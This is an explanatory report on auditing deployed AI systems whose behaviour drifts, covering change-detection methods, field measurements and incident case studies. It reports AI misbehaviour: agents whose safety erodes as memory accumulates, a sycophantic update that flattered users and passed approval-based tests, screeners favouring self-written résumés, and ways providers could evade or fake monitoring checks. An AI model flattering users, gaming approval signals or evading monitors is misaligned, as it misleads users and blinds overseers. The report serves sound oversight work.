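# How often and how thoroughly to audit deployed AI systems whose behaviour changes

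## What does it mean to audit an AI system that keeps changing?

An audit of an AI system is a structured check against stated criteria by someone other than the people who built it. Companies and public authorities use audits to judge whether a system is fair, safe or accurate enough to rely on. But an audit describes the system as it was on the days of testing, and AI systems in use keep changing afterwards.

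Suppose a company screens job applications with an AI tool. In January an outside firm tests the tool for bias and passes it. In March the tool's supplier replaces the language model inside it with a newer one. In November the company still shows applicants the January certificate. Nobody has lied, and the January tests may have been excellent, but no outside firm has tested the version now in use. This timing is realistic. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they hire with, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year, as Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026).

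Researchers have not settled how soon an AI system should be checked again. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) listed how often to monitor among the field's open questions, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Audits, monitoring and checks

Writers on auditing disagree about how much an audit should cover. For Facchini, an audit measures a system's output against a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a developer's activities, records and claims too, so that the audit covers how the company decides to release a model as well as what the model does. Both want auditors to be independent of those they audit. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance"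 instead of "audit" when a product team tests its own product.

Monitoring is repeated, mostly automatic measurement of a system while it is in use. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) distinguishes monitors, which report violations as they happen, from auditors, who mainly examine what the system has already done. In practice the two roles overlap, since an outside auditor can run a monitor and can also test a live system. A check is any single test, whether part of an audit or of monitoring.

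### What the auditor has to examine

Auditing an AI system that screens job applications involves more than the model, because other parts of the system also affect what happens to an applicant. The employer's program sends the application to the model's provider, where serving software chooses which model will answer and with what settings. The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The system prompt, which comes before the application text, contains the operator's standing instructions (here the employer's, on what to look for and how to score it). Safety filters, often smaller AI models known as classifiers, can block the request or the reply. Tools let the model search a database or send an email, and memory carries notes over from earlier cases. Finally, a recruiter reads the score and decides whether to follow it.

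A fault can enter at any of these points. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats models, data pipelines, infrastructure and users together because failures can also arise where two subsystems meet. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one part in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole. An auditor who tests the model without the employer's prompt and filters risks making this error.

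### How a deployed system changes

A provider can change how it serves a model while the name, and officially the model, stay the same. Facchini calls this version drift. According to Anthropic's customer documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model name never change, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next piece of text) can. Anthropic warns that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

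Product drift occurs when a provider replaces or retires the model behind a service, or redirects requests to a different model. On 8 October 2026 Google announced that it was automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been generally available for eight weeks. A hiring tool whose code specified 3.7 could have kept running, without an error message, on a model its auditor had never tested.

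Instructions and filters can change too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, in January 2026 to make its default personality more conversational. A filter change can have larger effects. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, flags harmless coding requests more often than before, and passes whatever it blocks to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer with a harmless debugging question might therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, with a notice saying so. Facchini counts this case as version drift because the weights did not change, so the categories overlap. It still helps to treat instructions and filters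 as a separate category, since the operator can edit its own without the provider doing anything.

Changing an AI system's tools changes what it can do. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let developers replace the full list of tools in a running session of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps). Some of the new tools take effect the next time the software calls the model. An agent that could only read files during an audit might be able to send them elsewhere an hour later.

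An agent's behaviour can change as it builds up memory, even if no one edits the system. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it had built up a memory of past tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent's safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether ordinary use, with no attacker involved, can have a similar effect over weeks. In one scenario, an agent handles so many routine requests involving passwords and service settings that it stops masking them. The paper also notes that if an email agent behaves worse over time, the cause may be a change in the email it receives rather than its memory.

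The last possibility, that the system stays the same while its users or inputs change, is a separate category. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) started from 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools were common, and tested whether language models used as screeners prefer résumés that they wrote themselves. According to *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), they did so in 67–82% of comparisons with equivalent human-written résumés, which gives a candidate who uses the screener's own model a 23–60% better chance of reaching the shortlist. The study did not follow a tool over time, but an audit that used human-written résumés in January could not have found this bias, and by November the bias may determine who gets interviews if many applicants have started using the same model. If the supplier then replaces the screener's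 model, which is a form of product drift, the advantage presumably passes to applicants who write with the new one.

### Who decides, and who can see

| Change | Who decides | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Version drift | The model's provider | The provider; outsiders may find a general warning, rarely a date |
| Product drift | The model's provider | Anyone who reads the provider's changelog or retirement notices |
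| System prompt and filters | The provider for its own, the operator for its own | Whoever made the change |
| Tools | The operator, or the tool's supplier | The operator, if the supplier announces its changes |
| Memory | Nobody in particular; it grows with use | The operator, if it keeps and reads the record |
| Users and inputs | The users | The operator, in its own traffic |

Accountability is hardest in the first two rows. The employer answers for the hiring tool and the auditor vouches for it, yet neither decides when the model changes. Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of six firms and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of a change. Providers that disclose a change do so on a website, so an auditor who looks only at the model's answers will not learn of it. One author coded the passages in a single round, so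 some classifications may be open to dispute, but the absence of any such guarantee is a fairly simple finding. The finding does not apply to an organisation that runs a model on its own machines from weights it holds, because that organisation decides when the model changes.

Auditors also differ in what they can inspect. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, a company's own teams can inspect the model's internals and training, outside auditors trusted by the company can inspect some of this, and independent researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. A change to a filter may be obvious to the company's own teams but look like random variation to everyone else. Diakopoulos adds that an auditor may need access from both the company operating the system and the company that developed the underlying model.

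Outsiders have the least visibility into systems that a developer uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that such systems have no release dates that could be used to schedule an assessment. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite the system prompt or connect new tools, and the company can keep training the model on its own data. No customers can complain about the system and no journalists can try it, so outsiders may not know that it exists.

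### From change to detection to repair

"How often and how thoroughly" combines three quantities. The check interval is the time between checks. Detection power is the probability that a check finds a fault that is present. Coverage is the share of relevant behaviours, users and situations that a check examines.

Power and coverage are easy to confuse. Suppose the January audit of the hiring tool used only applications for office jobs. It would miss a fault in how the tool scores nurses, even with ten times as many applications, because nursing jobs are outside its coverage. It could also miss a fault in how the tool scores office workers because it lacks power. If that fault shows up in one application in a thousand, a test with two hundred applications will probably miss it. The lightest of the four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, usually a few weeks of testing, has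 a similar limit on power. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not those that take sophisticated effort to draw out.

The three quantities together determine the detection delay, which is the time between a harmful change and someone establishing that it happened. Suppose the employer adds quarterly checks, and the new model marks down applicants with career gaps.

| Date | Event | Days since the change |
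|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The tool passes its audit | – |
| 10 March | The supplier replaces the model, and the fault begins | 0 |
| 15 April | A quarterly check misses the fault | 36 |
| 15 July | The next check raises an alarm | 127 |
| 29 July | Analysts confirm the fault and trace it to March | 141 |
| 12 August | The supplier repairs the tool | 155 |

The detection delay is 141 days: 36 days waiting for a check, 91 more because that check missed the fault, and 14 to confirm the alarm. Harm continues for another two weeks until the repair, which does not help the people the tool has already turned down. With only a yearly audit, the first chance to find the fault would have come after 311 days.

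A little arithmetic gives the average case. Let checks come every *T* days, let the change be equally likely on any day, and let each check have an independent chance *p* of finding the fault. The average time until a check finds it is

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*

where the first term is the wait for the next check and the second is the time lost to checks that miss. With quarterly checks (*T* = 91) and *p* = 0.5, that comes to about 137 days. Halving the interval brings it down to 68. Keeping the interval and raising *p* to 1 brings it down to 46, so in this example doubling the power of each check does more than doubling the number of checks. The assumption of independence is generous, though. A check that repeats the same tests will tend to miss the same fault again, and for a fault outside its coverage *p* is zero, so it never finds the fault at any interval.

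The formula also assumes that a fault lasts until someone finds it, and some don't. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally lowered the "Extended" setting for how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers, and restored it 25 days later, on 4 February. The company didn't say when its staff noticed, so the detection delay is unknown. A quarterly check by an outsider would have had only about a 27% chance of falling within those 25 days. In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring that was already counting content flags had picked up a rise in them. An unintended cut in reasoning time would probably not have raised any flags.

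## How often do deployed models change, and can outsiders tell?

Outside measurements suggest that a model sold under one fixed name changes a little less than once a year on average, and about twice a year at some companies. The main evidence comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025). They had no help from the companies they monitored, and they needed a test cheap enough to run every hour on hundreds of services and sensitive enough to detect small changes in models whose output varies even when the model hasn't changed.

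### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software then picks one. A log probability is the natural logarithm of such a probability, so a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 becomes −4.6. Some services return the log probabilities of the five to twenty most likely tokens with the answer. These numbers are more informative than the answer because a slight change to the model can shift them without changing which token is picked.

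An auditor can't simply check whether today's numbers equal yesterday's. They wobble even when nobody has touched the model, partly because the provider's machines process many customers' requests together and partly because consecutive requests may go to different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with log probabilities.
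2. Repeat this until there are *N* responses from an earlier period and *N* from a later one.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. Where a response lacks a token that appears in others, fill in the lowest value from that response.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
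5. Run a permutation test: pool all 2*N* responses, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and compute *S* again. Do this many times. The share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose two tokens average −0.7 and −1.2 in January, and −0.9 and −1.1 in March. The differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so *S* is 0.15. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce an *S* of 0.15 or more, chance is a poor explanation, and the auditor concludes that the service has changed.

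To find the smallest change the test can detect, the group made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models (anyone can download their weights). They trained some a little further, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by its AUC, which here is the probability that comparing an altered model with the original gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

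| Method | What it compares | AUC | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so log probability tracking may be only slightly more accurate than the algebra questions. The difference in cost matters more, because at these prices watching 189 services for a year would cost about $26 with log probabilities and about $63,000 with algebra questions. An earlier public project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

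The new test also detected much smaller changes of some kinds. It reliably detected when the group had deleted one in every 1,024 weights, whereas model equality testing did so only when they had deleted half.

### What hourly checks found

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as one company serves it, so the same model at two companies counts as two endpoints. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before. They had no list of real changes to check their results against, so they set a high bar: *S* had to exceed 1.0 and also stand at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. (An ordinary 5% threshold would have flagged about one hourly test in twenty on an unchanged endpoint.)

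They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven of the providers.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Years of observation, all endpoints together | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
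| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

No provider has confirmed any of these changes. In mid-2025 the group wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so there may have been closer to 35 separate events.

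Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The published weights of such a model stay the same, but the company hosting it chooses the hardware, the software and the numerical precision, and any of these can alter the output. In the table, the seven companies that mainly host open-weight models account for 34 changes in 31.5 years of observation, or about 1.1 a year, while Azure, OpenAI and xAI together account for 3 in 11.3 years, or about 0.3 a year. The host can matter even for a closed model. Azure's GPT-4o changed once between June and December 2025, while the group saw no change over those months in a dated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI serves itself.

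The rates for individual providers are rough. Crusoe's is based on one change, and three of the nine changes at Fireworks happened on a single endpoint. The table shows no changes for OpenAI in 6.9 years, but if changes come at random, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. Anthropic and Google are not in the table.

### The chance that a change overtakes an audit

These rates make it possible to estimate how often an audit result outlives the model it describes. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

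1 − e^(−*rT*)

If the supplier of the hiring tool from the previous section uses an endpoint that changes 0.9 times a year, close to the overall average, the model has a 59% chance of changing between annual audits, which would make the earlier audit out of date. With quarterly audits, the chance is 20%. At the Fireworks rate of 2.2 changes a year, these chances rise to 89% and 42%. If the tool depends on two endpoints, say one to summarise résumés and one to score them, their rates add up. When each changes 0.9 times a year, the chance that at least one changes between annual audits is 83%.

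The assumption that changes occur at random seems to fit reasonably well. If 37 changes fell at random on 189 endpoints, each observed for the same length of time, they would affect about 34 different endpoints. The group found 29, so the changes were slightly clustered. The assumption would fail for a provider that updates everything on the same day each quarter, but an auditor who knew that schedule could test the day after.

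The formula understates how often the whole system changes, because it counts only changes in how the provider serves the model. It leaves out memory, new tools, the employer's edits to its prompt, and shifts in who applies. But the audit's conclusion may still be true after the model changes, because the tool may be just as fair as before.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Most services don't return log probabilities, so outsiders have only the text to examine. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, and 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

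Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this with what they call border inputs. These are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The trick depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking a token. If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by *d*, and the temperature is *t*, the leader's share of the answers is

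1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*t*))

If two tokens are exactly tied, each comes up half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small update to the model opens a gap of 0.05 between them. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's share rises from 50% to about 51%, and an auditor would need many thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%, and a handful of requests is enough. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes ever easier to detect on a tied prompt and ever harder to detect on a prompt with a single clear winner.

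Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations in the serving machinery make many near-ties behave like exact ones. The method, B3IT, finds them by sending random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline. Each later check takes 15 requests, three per prompt. On the benchmark of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest text-only method, a version of model equality testing, reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

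B3IT also works on commercial services. The group found border inputs on 73–78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, which is a case of product drift. Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, well above the 0.86 from log probability tracking. Because eight is a small number and the sample favoured cheap endpoints, the true rate for such services could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 5.

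### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

An auditor with no baseline from before the change can compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that collects about ten answers from each source to each of 20–25 prompts, and counts how often two answers have the same token or character in the same position. If answers from the same source match better than answers from different sources, the two sources differ. In simulations, the test had a median detection power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run.

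In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Some of the differences were large, with Perplexity's version of one Llama model differing from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A provider that recognises the test prompts could answer them with the advertised model and use a different one for everything else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by using ordinary user questions and asking each only once. For each of 100 questions, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model. The auditor then uses the local copy to score how predictable each answer's words are, and ranks the service's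 answer against the 100 local ones. If both run the same model, the service's ranks across all the questions should spread evenly from bottom to top, so bunching indicates that something differs.

The auditor pays for only 100 short answers, but producing the other 10,000 takes a graphics processor. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the test's detection power across those shares. The average was 0.86–0.90 when they added hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules, and 0.39–0.64 for heavy quantisation (4 bits per weight). For light quantisation (8 bits) it was 0.05–0.13, little better than the false alarm rate. The auditor must hold a copy of the weights, so the test can't cover closed models such as GPT or Claude.

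### Resold models

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which gives one more company the chance to swap it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers chose popular resellers that openly bypass regional restrictions, so the failure rate is weak evidence about mainstream marketplaces. They note that a reseller that passes once may switch models the following week.

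Checking a model's identity has become very cheap. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models tend to favour particular answers, which differ from model to model. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. The whole survey cost $34.44. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, a test of identity based on these answers wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten of these pairs, the providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models.

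For closed models, the official service can act as the trusted copy. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by substituting each one for every other. Each audit took 250 requests. For the four models they studied most closely, an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents and was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

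An audit of the hiring tool could include such a test at almost no cost. If the auditor can query the supplier's endpoint directly, the test would show whether the supplier is getting the model it pays for.

### What the tests miss

A test that compares neighbouring periods can miss slow drift. Suppose the log probabilities at an endpoint move by an average of 0.01 a day. After 100 days the total shift is 1.0, which is the field study's threshold, but the difference between one day and the next is still only 0.01. The 37 suspected changes are therefore all sudden steps, and the study can't show how much gradual drift there was.

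Comparing each new sample with a fixed baseline solves this problem. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every few hours and adds up the evidence over time, so that many weak signs can together trigger an alarm. In trials with hourly checks, the system detected a new model, new serving software or quantisation at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. It needs 800 short requests per check, compared with 15 for B3IT.

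Light fine-tuning is also hard to detect. Companies often adjust a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In the log probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found that 256 steps of LoRA changed one small model about as much as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods in their benchmark performed poorly at detecting this change. Heavier LoRA training is detectable. Zhu and colleagues used it to train models on 500 examples at a much higher learning rate, and their test detected the difference within the first pass through the data.

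Tests that check only the first token could also miss a change that shortens answers or cuts the time a model spends reasoning, since neither has to affect how the answer begins. Such a test might have missed OpenAI's accidental cut to the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026. Models with hidden reasoning are a problem for these tests too, because the first token the customer sees comes after a long computation that the customer can't inspect. Bruckner left such models out, and B3IT failed on two endpoints that hide the reasoning.

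Providers can also block the tests or fake the results. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there. A provider could store its old reply to the letter "x" and keep sending it after an update. Chauvin and colleagues think this unlikely, because exposure would do more damage than the undisclosed update itself.

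### When a detected change is harmless

A sensitive test picks up many changes that don't matter. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Model equality testing flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial, which Zhu and colleagues traced to a missing space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the model only about a fifth of the time.

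New instructions can also set off an alarm. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and varied only its settings. When DeepSeek Flash was asked for lowercase or direct answers, the test rejected the model at least 99% of the time. The test can't distinguish a new instruction from a new model, and either could be harmless or serious for the people affected.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study made many people aware that a service could get worse at a task, but because it compared openly dated versions, it didn't show that a model had changed under a fixed name.

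*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, criticised an earlier version of the study for testing only primes. It argued that the models were guessing, and that GPT-4 had switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite". The later version tested equal numbers of primes and composites, which answers part of this objection, since constant guessing would have scored about 50% in March as well. However, the June model did call almost every number composite. It had stopped working through the steps as instructed, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. That looks more like a change in how the model responded to a particular prompt than a loss of mathematical ability, but a business that relied on that prompt would still have received worse answers.

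Some changes affect what an audit is meant to protect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that OpenAI can redirect to newer versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A one-token test might have detected a change, but only repeating the long-conversation test could show what had changed.

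## How long have past faults gone unnoticed?

In the best-documented cases, companies took between a few hours and about five weeks to establish that a change had made a deployed AI system worse. In one more unusual case, OpenAI took about four months to find the cause. Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, written after they had fixed the fault. The companies usually give precise dates and admit which tests failed, but they disclose much less about how many people the fault affected.

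### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It ran fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Its safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users.

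None of these checks measured flattery. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but nobody had turned it into a test that a new version had to pass. The A/B test favoured the update, but OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and its A/B tests judge a version partly by the same ratings. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test, so a bigger one might only have made the company more confident in the update.

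Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the quantitative results over their impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, OpenAI staff could see a problem. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery and started restoring the old version on Monday. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users had it by late Tuesday. Detection therefore took about three days, and repair took two more. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how many people got the flattering answers, but it put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

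### Faults in a small share of requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. They were harder to notice because most requests went through normally.

On 5 August Anthropic's router began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so one user could have repeated problems while another saw nothing wrong.

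Starting on 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made the model produce a token that made no sense, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code.

At about the same time (both 25 and 26 August appear in the account), new code for picking tokens exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip. The bug could exclude the most probable token. This depended partly on how many requests the chip was processing together and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

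Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the scores were noisy. For example, if a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, sending 0.8% of them to a server that gets every answer wrong lowers the score by about 6 questions. Chance alone typically moves it by about 13. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the same assumption gives a fall of 128 questions, which would be obvious.

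A fault that barely changes an average can still affect many people. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at the original rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late August, when they had become so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

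Anthropic reversed the corrupting change on 2 September and released a routing fix on 4 September, which took until 18 September to reach every platform. Also on 4 September, it removed the code behind the compiler fault from Claude Haiku 3.5, but it removed it from Claude Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), announced that day that staff had identified the root causes.

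### Changes around the model

In spring 2026 users of Claude Code again complained that it had got worse. This time the causes were in the product built around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, developers who called the models directly through the company's API were not affected. The cheap tests from the previous section query a model directly, so they would probably have detected no change.

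One of the three causes was a deliberate change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had made the model slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter, which seemed a fair trade. Anthropic announced the change inside the program, and users soon said the program felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

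On 26 March, Anthropic engineers released a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it inside the company. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

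Tracking how often the service reused stored work from earlier turns might have been an easier way to spot this bug, because it requires no judgement about the quality of answers. Deleting the reasoning also prevented that reuse, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reported hitting their usage limits early.

The last change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, staff used a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

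Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but again had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation. Some users felt the company was dismissing them. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of users the changes affected.

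### A change that OpenAI measured and set aside

A company can also detect a change and decide that it doesn't matter. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff counted how often it used certain words. A safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

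The numbers didn't look especially alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and OpenAI investigated again. This time, staff broke the figures down by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

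When OpenAI trained the model to have a "Nerdy" personality, it unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them, and these spread to answers outside that personality. The company retired "Nerdy" in mid-March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so it produced the metaphors too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress them.

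Mentions of goblins are mostly harmless, but a bias against a group of people could presumably spread from a small part of a product in the same way, and an overall average would make it look just as minor.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

The faults noticed most quickly were in Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. One version answers posts on the social network X, where anyone can read the replies.

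At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what they had asked. One baseball podcast had only asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The episode lasted a few hours, and xAI explained it the following night, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

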